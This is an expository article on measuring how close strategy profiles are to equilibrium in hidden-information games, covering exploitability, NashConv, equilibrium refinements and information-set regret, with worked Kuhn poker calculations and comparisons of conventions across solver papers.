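# Exploitability and maximum information-set regret: measuring how close a strategy profile is to equilibrium in games with hidden information

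## Games with hidden information and what an equilibrium requires

Exploitability and maximum information-set regret measure how far the strategies in a game are from equilibrium. Researchers apply them to games with hidden information, such as poker, in which players must act without knowing everything that has happened so far. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017) note in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* that the program Libratus beat a team of top specialists at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017, and that another program, DeepStack, beat a group of professionals. Both programs relied on Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In games of that size, a program can only approximate an equilibrium, so its developers need to measure the error. Which measure suits them depends on what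 they require of an equilibrium beyond this usual definition.

### The game tree and Kuhn poker

Game theorists represent such a game as a tree. Each node is a position, meaning the full history of moves up to that point, and each branch is an action. At every position before the end, either a player moves or chance does, with fixed probabilities, as when a dealer shuffles. Each leaf has a payoff for every player. To represent hidden information, positions are grouped into information sets. The player to move cannot tell apart the positions in an information set, and so must act the same way at all of them. *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (2017) formally defines a game as a tuple of exactly these parts.

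Real poker has far too many positions to draw. Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, cut it down to a game that one can solve by hand. Each player puts one unit into the pot and draws one card from a pack of three. Kuhn numbered the cards 1, 2 and 3; later writers usually call them jack, queen and king, from lowest to highest. Nobody sees the third card. Player 1 then bets one unit or passes, and play follows one of five courses:

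| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | higher card wins 1 |
| pass | bet | pass | player 2 wins 1 |
| pass | bet | bet | higher card wins 2 |
| bet | pass | | player 1 wins 1 |
| bet | bet | | higher card wins 2 |

In poker terms, a pass in reply to a bet is a fold, and a bet in reply to a bet is a call. Six possible deals and five possible betting sequences give 30 plays, one for each leaf of the game tree. The players act at 24 positions, which form twelve information sets, six for each player. Each set contains two positions because a player who holds the queen, for example, knows the betting so far but not whether the opponent has the jack or the king.

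Most of the theory assumes perfect recall, meaning that no player ever forgets a card they saw or an action they took. Kroer (2022), in *Lecture Note 6*, defines this precisely as the condition that, for each of a player's information sets, either the player's last information set and action are the same at every position in it, or the player has not acted before at any of them. A player who looked at their card, passed, and then forgot the card would violate this condition.

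A behavioural strategy gives a probability for each action at each of a player's information sets. In Kuhn poker this takes six numbers per player, since every choice is between two actions. A player can instead mix among complete deterministic plans, of which Kuhn counted 27 for player 1 and 64 for player 2. A strategy profile, written $\sigma$, is one strategy for each player.

Given a profile, the reach probability of a position $h$ is the product of all the probabilities along the path to it. It splits into factors according to who made the moves:

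$$\pi^\sigma(h)=\pi_c(h)\,\pi_1^\sigma(h)\,\pi_2^\sigma(h),$$

where $c$ stands for chance. The reach probability of an information set is the sum over its positions. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, call a player's own factor the realization weight, and point out that under perfect recall it is the same at every position in one of that player's information sets. Only chance and the opponents make one position in the set likelier than another. Player $i$'s expected payoff is then the sum over leaves $z$ of reach probability times payoff, $u_i(\sigma)=\sum_z \pi^\sigma(z)\,u_i(z)$.

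Player 1 has an information set for holding the king, having passed, and now facing a bet. Suppose player 1 opens with a bet on the king with probability $\gamma$, and player 2, after a pass, bets the jack with probability 1/3 and never bets the queen. Chance deals player 1 the king and player 2 the jack with probability 1/6, so play reaches this information set with probability $\frac16(1-\gamma)\frac13=(1-\gamma)/18$. The other position in the set, where player 2 holds the queen, adds zero to this probability.

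### Best responses, equilibrium and the value of a game

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against the fixed strategies of the others. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so that for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $\sigma_i'$

$$u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})\le u_i(\sigma),$$

with $\sigma_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone but $i$. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm define the approximate version by adding a tolerance: in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. A Nash equilibrium is the case $\varepsilon=0$.

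In a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, and equilibrium takes on a stronger meaning. The most that player 1 can guarantee against any opponent equals the least to which player 2 can hold player 1:

$$\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\min_{\sigma_2}\max_{\sigma_1}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=v.$$

This common number $v$ is the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy guarantees its player the value against any opponent, and any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. A program can therefore compute such a strategy in advance and play it against unknown opponents.

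Kuhn found that the value of his game is $-1/18$ for player 1, who is at a disadvantage because they act first. Player 1 has a family of equilibrium strategies, in which the probability $\gamma$ of opening with a bet on the king can be anything from 0 to 1. With the jack, player 1 opens with a bet (a bluff) with probability $\gamma/3$ and always folds to a bet after passing. With the queen, player 1 always passes at first, then calls a bet with probability $\gamma/3+1/3$. If player 1 passes with the king, they always call a bet. Player 2 has a single equilibrium strategy. With the jack, player 2 bluffs a third of the time after a pass and always folds to a bet. With the queen, player 2 always passes after a pass and calls a bet a third of the time. With the king, player 2 always bets after a pass and always calls a bet.

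### Where play never arrives

If $\gamma=1$, player 1 always opens with a bet on the king, so the information set "king, passed, facing a bet" has reach probability zero. Folding there would be a clear mistake, since the king cannot lose and a call wins two units, while a fold loses one. But if player 1's strategy is changed to fold there, the profile remains a Nash equilibrium, because player 1's expected payoff does not change and player 2 cannot bring play to that point to profit from the mistake.

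This freedom has limits, as the other end of the family shows. With $\gamma=0$, player 1 never opens with a bet, but player 2's strategy must still call such a bet with the queen with probability $q=1/3$. With the jack, player 1 loses one unit by passing and expects $-\frac12-\frac32q$ from betting, so betting is better whenever $q$ is below 1/3. With the king, player 1 expects $\frac76$ from passing and $1+\frac q2$ from betting, so betting is better whenever $q$ is above 1/3. Any other $q$ would therefore let player 1 gain by opening with a bet. *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1991) discusses a looser case, in which a player may take a certain action at an unreached information set with any probability up to one half without giving the opponent a reason to deviate.

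Nash equilibrium restricts play at an unreached information set only enough to deter the other players from steering the game there. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm note that in a two-player zero-sum game, the only guarantee in those parts of the tree is that the strategy concedes no more than the value of the game. If the opponent reaches one of them by mistake, the strategy may let the opponent recover everything the mistake lost.

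A Nash equilibrium strategy can give up a great deal at decision points that equilibrium play never reaches. Farina (2021), in *Sequential irrationality and Nash equilibrium refinements*, illustrates this with Guess-the-Ace, a game from Miltersen and Sørensen. A dealer shuffles a full deck. Player 1 may end the game at once or offer 1,000 dollars to player 2 for guessing correctly whether the top card is the ace of spades. In every equilibrium player 1 ends the game, so player 2 never moves. Every strategy of player 2 is therefore part of some equilibrium, including the one that guesses "ace of spades". If player 1 made the offer by mistake, that guess would win about 19 dollars on average, and the opposite guess about 981.

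This problem also matters in practice. Miltersen and Sørensen quote a 1997 complaint about it by Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, who had written a program called GALA for solving such games. Suppose a player's strategy guarantees a win of 1 dollar, and the opponent makes a mistake that offers an immediate 10,000 dollars. The player may carry on playing for the 1 dollar, and the strategy is still optimal by definition.

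Removing dominated strategies, those that another strategy matches or beats whatever the opponent does, solves the problem in Guess-the-Ace but not in a variant that Farina also describes. In the variant, player 1 may choose to give the money away even after a wrong guess. Player 2 can then hope that the gift will follow only the silly guess, so that guess is no longer dominated, though it is no more sensible than before.

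### Sequential rationality and trembling hands

Economists met the same problem decades earlier and developed refinements of Nash equilibrium to address it. In 1965, Reinhard Selten first proposed requiring an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the tree that forms a complete game by itself. This requirement adds little in poker. For example, the only subgame of Kuhn poker is the whole game, because the information sets connect the six deals.

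*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) imposes the requirement at information sets instead. A strategy is sequentially rational if every decision in it is part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game. To check this, a player needs beliefs, which assign a probability to each position in an information set, given that play has reached that set. Bayes' rule determines these probabilities when the set is reached with positive probability. In Kuhn poker, when player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, she knows that player 1 bets the king three times as often as the jack, so she believes player 1 holds the king with probability 3/4. Calling then has an expected payoff of $-2\cdot\frac34+2\cdot\frac14=-1$, the same as folding, so any mix of the two is optimal.

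At $\gamma=0$, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. Kreps and Wilson instead take beliefs from a sequence of profiles that give every action positive probability and converge to the profile in question. A profile that is sequentially rational at every information set under such beliefs is a sequential equilibrium. Letting $\gamma$ shrink towards zero within Kuhn's family again gives a belief of 3/4. No belief makes it rational to fold the king.

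Sequential equilibrium can also be characterized without explicit beliefs. Roger Myerson and Philip Reny proved this characterization in 2020, and *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) starts from it. The result applies to finite games with perfect recall in which every chance move has positive probability. In such a game, a strategy profile is a sequential equilibrium profile exactly when it is the limit, as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, of profiles that give every action positive probability and in which each player is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal payoff at every information set, given that play has reached it. Information-set regret measures how far a player falls short of that optimal payoff.

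Selten's second proposal, from 1975, removes unreached information sets. In a perturbed game, every action must have at least a small fixed probability $\xi$, as if each player's hand might tremble, so play has some chance of reaching every part of the tree. An extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE) is a limit of Nash equilibria of perturbed games as the forced probabilities go to zero. Selten showed in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that every finite game with perfect recall has at least one EFPE. In perturbed Kuhn poker, player 1 sometimes passes with the king and faces a bet. Folding then lowers player 1's expected payoff, so the blunder disappears from the equilibrium.

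Eric van Damme introduced quasi-perfect equilibrium in *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* (1984). In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, players allow for their opponents' future mistakes but not their own, whereas in an extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE) they allow for both. Miltersen and Sørensen show the difference with a one-player game. Action L ends the game with the best payoff, while action R leads to a second choice between that same payoff and one unit less. In an EFPE the player chooses L because they might make a mistake at the second choice. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium the player may choose either L or R.

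EFPE looks like the more careful notion in this example, but Jean-François Mertens found a two-player voting game in which every EFPE uses a dominated strategy. Quasi-perfection excludes such strategies in two-player games, and Mertens concluded that it was the better concept. The choice between the two rarely changes which equilibria qualify, since Pimienta and Shen show in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* that perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium coincide in generic games, roughly those without coincidences among the payoffs. Quasi-perfect equilibria can still include foolish strategies, as in a variation on matching pennies described in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026).

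### Why solvers stop at an approximation

In principle, a computer can find all of this exactly. Linear programming, a method for optimizing under linear constraints, solves two-player zero-sum games in time polynomial in the size of the tree. *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games* (Farina and Gatti, 2016) proved that this extends to EFPE.

Kroer, Farina and Sandholm put the practical limit of linear programming at games with roughly $10^8$ nodes, even for plain Nash equilibrium. Beyond that, each step takes too much computation and the program may not fit in memory. For refinements, the perturbations that provably lead to an exact answer are also so small that the software needs exact fractions instead of decimals, which makes it extremely slow. Farina describes a method that tries larger perturbations first and runs three to four orders of magnitude faster,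 but it still has to solve linear programs.

Solvers for large games therefore improve a strategy over many passes. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) adjusts the strategy at each information set separately, while first-order methods take gradient steps on the whole strategy. A pass usually takes time at most proportional to the size of the game. According to Kroer's lecture note, the guaranteed error after $T$ passes shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ for CFR and $1/T$ for the best first-order methods. It reaches zero only in the limit, so whoever runs the solver has to stop it at some point and report how close the result is to equilibrium.

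If a solver stops before it converges, its approximate strategy profile also gives a tiny reach probability to many information sets that an exact equilibrium would never reach. Mistakes at these sets barely affect the overall payoff, so judging a solver by that payoff does little to penalize them. Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, give poor play on such branches as their reason for computing approximate EFPEs.

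Suppose a solver for Kuhn poker returns a strategy for player 1 that opens with a bet 99.9 per cent of the time when holding the king, and otherwise checks, then folds if player 2 bets. Against player 2's equilibrium strategy, folding the king costs 3 units compared with calling, but the situation is so rare that the average loss is about 0.00017 units per hand. Exploitability counts this kind of mistake at the smaller figure, and information-set regret counts it at the larger.

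## Exploitability: definition, conventions and exact computation

In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no player's gain from deviating exceeds a fixed tolerance. Exploitability measures the gains themselves. Player $i$'s deviation gain is the payoff of a best response minus the payoff the player already gets:

$$\delta_i(\sigma)=\max_{\sigma_i'}u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma).$$

It cannot be negative, because keeping the present strategy is always an option. A profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player's deviation gain is zero. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, add up the gains to get a quantity called NashConv, and divide it by the number of players $n$ to get exploitability:

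$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i(\sigma),\qquad \text{exploitability}(\sigma)=\frac{\text{NashConv}(\sigma)}{n}.$$

OpenSpiel is a software library of games and solvers. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the standard library for deep reinforcement learning in games with hidden information. Other authors use "exploitability" for different quantities, some of them twice as large.

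### Why nobody needs to know the value of the game

In a two-player zero-sum game, $u_1(\sigma)+u_2(\sigma)=0$, so the payoffs subtracted in the two deviation gains cancel. This leaves the sum of the two best-response values:

$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma)=\max_{\sigma_1'}u_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2)+\max_{\sigma_2'}u_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2')=\max_{\sigma_1'}u_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2)-\min_{\sigma_2'}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2').$$

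The last expression is the saddle-point gap, the most that player 1 could win against $\sigma_2$ minus the amount that $\sigma_1$ guarantees. The value of the game lies between the two, so a small gap also gives a close estimate of the value. If the payoffs add up to a constant $k$ instead of zero, as in chess scored 1, ½ and 0, Lanctot and colleagues subtract $k$ from the sum of the best-response values.

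This cancellation makes the measure practical. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out that finding the value of a game is in general as hard as finding an optimal strategy, so a measure that required the value would be of little use to someone still looking for that strategy. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) derive the same formula from the way people play poker. Players swap seats after every hand, so any advantage from a seat cancels out and the value of a pair of hands is zero. Exploitability is then the average amount per hand that an opponent who knows the whole profile would win by playing each seat half the time.

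### Computing a best response

Once the opponent's strategy is fixed, the opponent's moves can be treated as chance events, and the player faces a single-player decision problem. Johanson and colleagues describe the conventional solution, a single walk over the game tree.

On the way down the tree, the program tracks the product of the chance probabilities and the opponent's action probabilities along the path to each position. It leaves out the best responder's own probabilities because it has yet to choose them. At each leaf, it multiplies the product by the best responder's payoff. On the way back up, it adds the values of the branches at chance nodes and the opponent's nodes, since the leaf values already include the probabilities. At each of the best responder's information sets, it adds up each action's value over all the positions in the set and picks one action for the whole set,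 the one with the largest total.

Burch (2017), in *Time and Space*, states this as a recursion over information sets. With leaves written out separately, the best-response value of action $a$ at information set $I$ is

$$B_i(I,a)=\sum_{z\in L(I,a)}\pi_c(z)\,\pi_{-i}^\sigma(z)\,u_i(z)+\sum_{J\in N(I,a)}B_i(J),\qquad B_i(I)=\max_a B_i(I,a).$$

Here $L(I,a)$ contains the leaves that play can reach after $a$ without player $i$ moving again, and $N(I,a)$ contains player $i$'s next information sets after $a$. The factor $\pi_{-i}^\sigma(z)$ is the opponent's contribution to the reach probability. The best-response value of the whole game is the sum of $B_i$ over the player's first information sets, plus the terms for any leaves reached before the player moves.

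The program must choose actions at the deepest information sets first, because the value of passing with a queen depends on what the player will do if the opponent then bets. This order is possible because, under perfect recall, a player's information sets form a tree. The resulting strategy can be deterministic, since a mixture of actions cannot be worth more than the best action in it.

Choosing the best move at each position separately, as a chess program would, gives the wrong best response in a game with hidden information. Timbers and colleagues explain that a search on the true position produces a player who acts as if they could see the opponent's hidden information, which a best response is not allowed to do. In Kuhn's equilibrium with $\gamma=1$, for example, calling and folding are worth the same to player 2 with the queen. A program that chose position by position would call against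 the jack and fold against the king. It would put player 2's best-response value at 2/9 of a unit per hand instead of the true 1/18. This error of 1/6 would make an exact equilibrium look exploitable.

### The uniformly random profile in Kuhn poker

Suppose both players in Kuhn poker choose each action with probability one half at every information set. Each of the six deals has probability 1/6.

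When player 1 holds the queen, player 2 holds either the jack or the king, and each deal has probability $\frac16$. The deepest decision comes after player 1 passes and player 2 bets. Player 2 bets half the time, so each position has weight $\frac16\cdot\frac12=\frac1{12}$. Calling is worth $\frac{2}{12}-\frac{2}{12}=0$ and folding is worth $-\frac1{12}-\frac1{12}=-\frac16$, so player 1 should call. If player 2 passes instead, player 1 wins one unit against the jack and loses one against the king, so passing at the start is worth 0 overall. Betting at the start earns $\frac1{12}+\frac1{12}=\frac16$ when player 2 folds and a net 0 when player 2 calls. The best response therefore bets the queen, which contributes $\frac16$ to its value.

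The same calculation at all twelve information sets gives the following values. In each cell, the first number is for passing or folding and the second for betting or calling.

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, facing a bet after passing | −1/6, −1/3 | −1/6, 0 | −1/6, 1/3 |
| Player 1, opening | −1/3, −1/6 | 0, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Player 2, facing a bet | −1/6, −1/3 | −1/6, 0 | −1/6, 1/3 |
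| Player 2, after a pass | −1/6, −1/12 | 0, 1/12 | 1/6, 1/4 |

Player 1's best-response value is the sum of the larger numbers in the opening row, since the values of the later decisions are already included there:

$$-\tfrac16+\tfrac16+\tfrac12=\tfrac12.$$

Player 2 acts only once in a hand, so both of player 2's rows contribute to the best-response value. The larger numbers add up to 1/6 after a bet and 1/4 after a pass, so that value is 5/12. NashConv is therefore $\frac12+\frac5{12}=\frac{11}{12}$, and exploitability is half of that, $\frac{11}{24}$, or about 0.458 units per hand.

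The deviation gains also add up to 11/12. When both players act at random, the showdown payoffs cancel out over the six deals and only the folds matter. Player 2 folds to an opening bet in a quarter of hands, and player 1 folds after passing in an eighth, so player 1 wins 1/8 of a unit per hand on average. Player 1's deviation gain is therefore $\frac12-\frac18=\frac38$, and player 2's is $\frac5{12}+\frac18=\frac{13}{24}$. Player 1's random strategy earns well above the game's value of $-1/18$ against a random opponent, but loses 5/12 per hand to an opponent who plays a best response.

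The walk visits each position once, which is fast in Kuhn poker but slow in the games people actually play. Johanson and colleagues count $9.17\times10^{17}$ positions in two-player limit Texas hold'em, which would take ten years to visit at three billion per second. Faster methods rearrange the calculation to avoid most of this work. In 2026, Rudolph and colleagues released code that computes exact exploitability in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for five games, the largest with 29 billion positions.

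### Deviation gain and the loss of a single strategy

A deviation gain depends on both strategies in the profile. Someone who wants to know how good one strategy is by itself needs a different quantity, namely how far its guaranteed payoff falls short of the game's value. For player 1 this one-sided loss is

$$\ell_1(\sigma_1)=v-\min_{\sigma_2'}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2'),$$

and $\ell_2(\sigma_2)$ is the corresponding shortfall for player 2, whose value is $-v$. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, call this the exploitability of a strategy.

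A player can have no deviation gain and still have a very exploitable strategy. In rock-paper-scissors with one unit at stake, suppose player 1 always chooses rock and player 2 always chooses scissors. Player 1 already wins every round, so player 1's deviation gain is 0. Player 2 could switch to paper and win one unit instead of losing one, so player 2's deviation gain is 2. Yet the two strategies are equally exploitable, because the value of the game is 0 and either strategy can lose every round. Each therefore has a one-sided loss of 1, and these losses sum to 2, as the deviation gains do.

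The totals agree in every two-player zero-sum game, because

$$\delta_1(\sigma)=\ell_2(\sigma_2)+\big(v-u_1(\sigma)\big),\qquad \delta_2(\sigma)=\ell_1(\sigma_1)-\big(v-u_1(\sigma)\big).$$

Adding the two equations cancels the term in brackets. The subscripts are swapped because player 1's possible gain depends largely on the weaknesses of player 2's strategy.

In a solver's output, a player's deviation gain can therefore reflect a weakness in the opponent's strategy. In the earlier example, player 1 occasionally passes and folds the king, and here the rest of the strategy follows Kuhn's family with $\gamma=0.999$. Against player 2's equilibrium strategy, player 1's deviation gain is only the 1/6,000 of a unit per hand lost by folding. Player 2 could gain 4/6,000 by betting the jack and the queen whenever player 1 passes, because player 1 will now fold the king. Most of the deviation gain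 belongs to player 2, whose strategy is optimal and has a one-sided loss of zero. The entire NashConv of 5/6,000 is a loss in player 1's strategy.

Dividing NashConv between the two strategies in this way requires the game's value. Without that value, NashConv is still an upper bound on each strategy's loss, because neither loss can be negative.

### Rival conventions

Papers that report exploitability do not all define it the same way. Johanson and colleagues, Burch, and Rudolph and colleagues use half the sum of the best-response values, which matches OpenSpiel's definition for two players. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) use the whole sum. Their figures are NashConv values and must be halved for comparison with the first group.

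Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, instead uses the largest deviation gain of any player, which is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which the profile is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. No fixed factor converts this to the other measures, but with two players it lies between exploitability and twice exploitability. Ganzfried's algorithm minimizes the sum of the players' gains, which is a smoother function of the strategies. In three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, minimizing the sum brought the largest gain down to 0.0016, while minimizing the largest gain directly left it at 0.0236.

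For the uniformly random profile in Kuhn poker, the conventions give these results:

| Quantity reported | Example of use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of deviation gains | Fu and colleagues; Steinberger | 11/12 ≈ 0.917 |
| Sum divided by the number of players | Lanctot and colleagues; Burch | 11/24 ≈ 0.458 |
| Largest deviation gain | Ganzfried | 13/24 ≈ 0.542 |
| One-sided loss of player 1's strategy | Brown and Sandholm | 13/36 ≈ 0.361 |
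| One-sided loss of player 2's strategy | Brown and Sandholm | 5/9 ≈ 0.556 |

The meaning of an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium varies too. Timbers and colleagues require each one-sided loss to be at most $\varepsilon$, whereas the usual definition requires each player's gain from deviating to be at most $\varepsilon$. Rock against scissors is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium with $\varepsilon=1$ under the first definition, but only with $\varepsilon=2$ under the second. The same example explains a factor of two in Burch's thesis. Under the usual definition, an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium has exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$, but a profile with exploitability $\varepsilon$ is only guaranteed to be a $2\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, since all of the gain may belong to one player.

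Walton and Lisy (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, encountered these differing conventions when they tried to reproduce published results with OpenSpiel's algorithms. Some of the original papers reported exploitability and others NashConv, possibly in poker units, so they converted everything to the half-sum before comparing. Anyone who compares a new solver's curve with an old one has to do the same, or a difference in definition may look like a twofold improvement.

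### Poker units and the size of the number

Poker researchers usually state exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g or mb/g), where a game is one hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand of Texas hold'em. Because the stakes scale with the big blind, this unit makes results comparable across tables. Burch gives the example of a player who wins 2,000 chips in 1,000 games, which is an enormous 1,000 mbb/g if the big blind is 2 chips but a modest 20 mbb/g if it is 100 chips.

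A player who always folds loses the big blind in one seat and the small blind, which is half as large, in the other, for an average loss of 750 mbb/g. Johanson and colleagues use this figure as a reference point, along with a rule of thumb among professionals that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g. They report an exploitability of 1,163 mbb/g for always calling in limit hold'em. Timbers and colleagues give values of 1.50 and 2.33 big blinds for the same two strategies, almost exactly double, because they report NashConv.

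Smaller games have no blinds, so Steinberger measures Leduc poker, a game with six cards and two betting rounds, in thousandths of an ante, the stake each player puts in at the start. The random profile in Kuhn poker has an exploitability of 458 in this unit. For random play in Leduc, Timbers and colleagues report a NashConv of 4.74 antes, which is an exploitability of 2,370. Leduc has more and larger bets, so the higher figure does not mean that random play is five times worse there in any useful sense. Exploitability is best compared between solvers on the same game.

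Exploitability can also be much larger than any loss seen in a match. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent on Leduc with advantage actor-critic, a general reinforcement-learning method. Over 1,024 games, it lost an average of 0.72 antes per game to a near-equilibrium strategy computed with CFR+, a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimization. Its NashConv was 4.78, so a best response would have won 2.39 antes per game, slightly more than a best response wins against random play.

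However, computing a best response requires knowing every probability in the strategy beforehand. Johanson and colleagues think it unlikely that an opponent without this knowledge could win the full amount. Exploitability also does not depend on how hard the winning reply is to find. In an example from Timbers and colleagues, a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play is maximally exploitable, and so is a program that always resigns.

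## Regret at an information set, and its maximum

Exploitability is an average over whole games, so a mistake counts in proportion to how often play reaches it. Maximum information-set regret drops this weighting. It is the most that any player could still gain at any one decision point, once play has reached it. Researchers also use "regret" for what a learning algorithm accumulates while it runs, and for the counterfactual regret that gives CFR its name. Both are related to information-set regret but can be small when it is large.

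### What a learning algorithm accumulates

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced CFR and took their starting point from learning theory. Suppose the players play a game $T$ times, using the profile $\sigma^t$ in round $t$. Player $i$'s average overall regret compares the payoffs the player received with those of the best single strategy in hindsight:

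$$R_i^T=\frac1T\max_{\sigma_i'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}^t)-u_i(\sigma^t)\big).$$

This number describes a whole run and may be a poor measure of any one profile in it. If two players of rock-paper-scissors both choose rock, then both choose paper, then both choose scissors, every round is a tie. No single choice played in all three rounds would have done better, so both players have zero regret. Yet in each round either player could have won by switching, so each of the three profiles has a NashConv of 2.

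The average of the three profiles, which mixes the choices equally, is the equilibrium. This holds more generally. In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel when one adds their regrets, which leaves

$$R_1^T+R_2^T=\max_{\sigma_1'}u_1(\sigma_1',\bar\sigma_2)+\max_{\sigma_2'}u_2(\bar\sigma_1,\sigma_2')=\text{NashConv}(\bar\sigma).$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the average profile, which weights each round's action probabilities at an information set by the player's own probability of playing towards that set. Zinkevich and colleagues state that if both regrets are below $\varepsilon$, the average profile is a $2\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Low regret over a run therefore guarantees that the average profile has low exploitability, but not that it plays well at rarely reached decisions.

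When $T=1$, average overall regret equals the deviation gain. This explains why Kroer and colleagues label NashConv "the sum of player regrets" in one graph and plot information-set regret in another.

### Counterfactual regret

CFR breaks overall regret into pieces that a program can reduce separately, one for each information set. The weight of each piece is the probability that chance and the opponents allow play to reach the set:

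$$W_i^\sigma(I)=\sum_{h\in I}\pi_c(h)\,\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h).$$

This is how often play would reach $I$ if player $i$ did everything possible to get there. Let $u_i(\sigma\mid h)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff when play starts from position $h$, and let $\sigma_{I\to a}$ be the profile $\sigma$ with one change, that player $i$ always takes action $a$ at $I$. For a single profile, the counterfactual regret at $I$ is

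$$c_i(I)=\max_a\sum_{h\in I}\pi_c(h)\,\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)\,\big[u_i(\sigma_{I\to a}\mid h)-u_i(\sigma\mid h)\big].$$

For each action, CFR keeps an average of the sum over the run. In the next round, it plays each action with probability proportional to that action's positive regret, or picks one at random if no action has positive regret.

This weighting leaves out the player's own choices, so the algorithm keeps learning at information sets that are rarely visited because of those choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the weighting ensures learning at rarely visited information sets, but this does not hold for sets the opponent avoids. Ren and colleagues point out that the counterfactual values at those sets shrink along with the opponent's reach probability, so the regrets become too small to change the strategy.

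CFR uses only the proportions between regrets, so a small weight does no harm by itself. A weight that falls during a run does cause trouble. Early on, while both players act almost at random, the program accumulates large regrets at a set. Once the opponent learns to avoid the set, the new regrets are too small to outweigh the old ones, even if the old ones favour the wrong action.

### Regret once play has arrived

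Kroer and colleagues remove the weight. To compute their measure at an information set, one assumes that play has reached the set with probability one and uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each position in it:

$$\mu(h)=\frac{\pi^\sigma(h)}{\pi^\sigma(I)}=\frac{\pi_c(h)\,\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)}{W_i^\sigma(I)}.$$

The player's own factor cancels under perfect recall. The information-set regret is what the player would gain by switching to a best response at this set and at all their later ones:

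$$r_i(I)=\max_{\sigma_i'}\sum_{h\in I}\mu(h)\,u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}\mid h)-\sum_{h\in I}\mu(h)\,u_i(\sigma\mid h).$$

The maximum information-set regret of a profile is the largest $r_i(I)$ over all information sets of all players. *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*, by the same three researchers, uses the same measure and notes that this maximum need not go to zero when a solver converges to a Nash equilibrium.

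Computing these regrets takes little more work than computing exploitability. The best-response walk already computes $B_i(I)$, the weighted value of the best response from $I$ onwards. Dividing it by $W_i^\sigma(I)$ gives the first term of the formula, and a similar walk with the current strategy gives the second term.

Ren and colleagues use a version that changes only the action at $I$ and leaves the player's later play as it was. This one-step regret is

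$$r_i^{\text{one}}(I)=\max_a\sum_{h\in I}\mu(h)\big[u_i(\sigma_{I\to a}\mid h)-u_i(\sigma\mid h)\big].$$

Substituting the formula for $\mu(h)$ puts $W_i^\sigma(I)$ in the denominator of every term. It is the same for every action, so it can move outside the maximum:

$$r_i^{\text{one}}(I)=\frac{1}{W_i^\sigma(I)}\max_a\sum_{h\in I}\pi_c(h)\,\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)\big[u_i(\sigma_{I\to a}\mid h)-u_i(\sigma\mid h)\big]=\frac{c_i(I)}{W_i^\sigma(I)}.$$

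One-step regret is thus counterfactual regret divided by the reach probability of chance and the opponents. Ren and colleagues give the same relation but mention only the opponent's reach probability in the denominator. Chance must count as an opponent in their formula, or the result will be too small by a factor equal to the probability of the deal.

Zinkevich and colleagues also define a "full" counterfactual regret in their appendix, for use in a proof. It lets the player change all later decisions as well. Dividing it by the same weight gives Kroer and colleagues' version.

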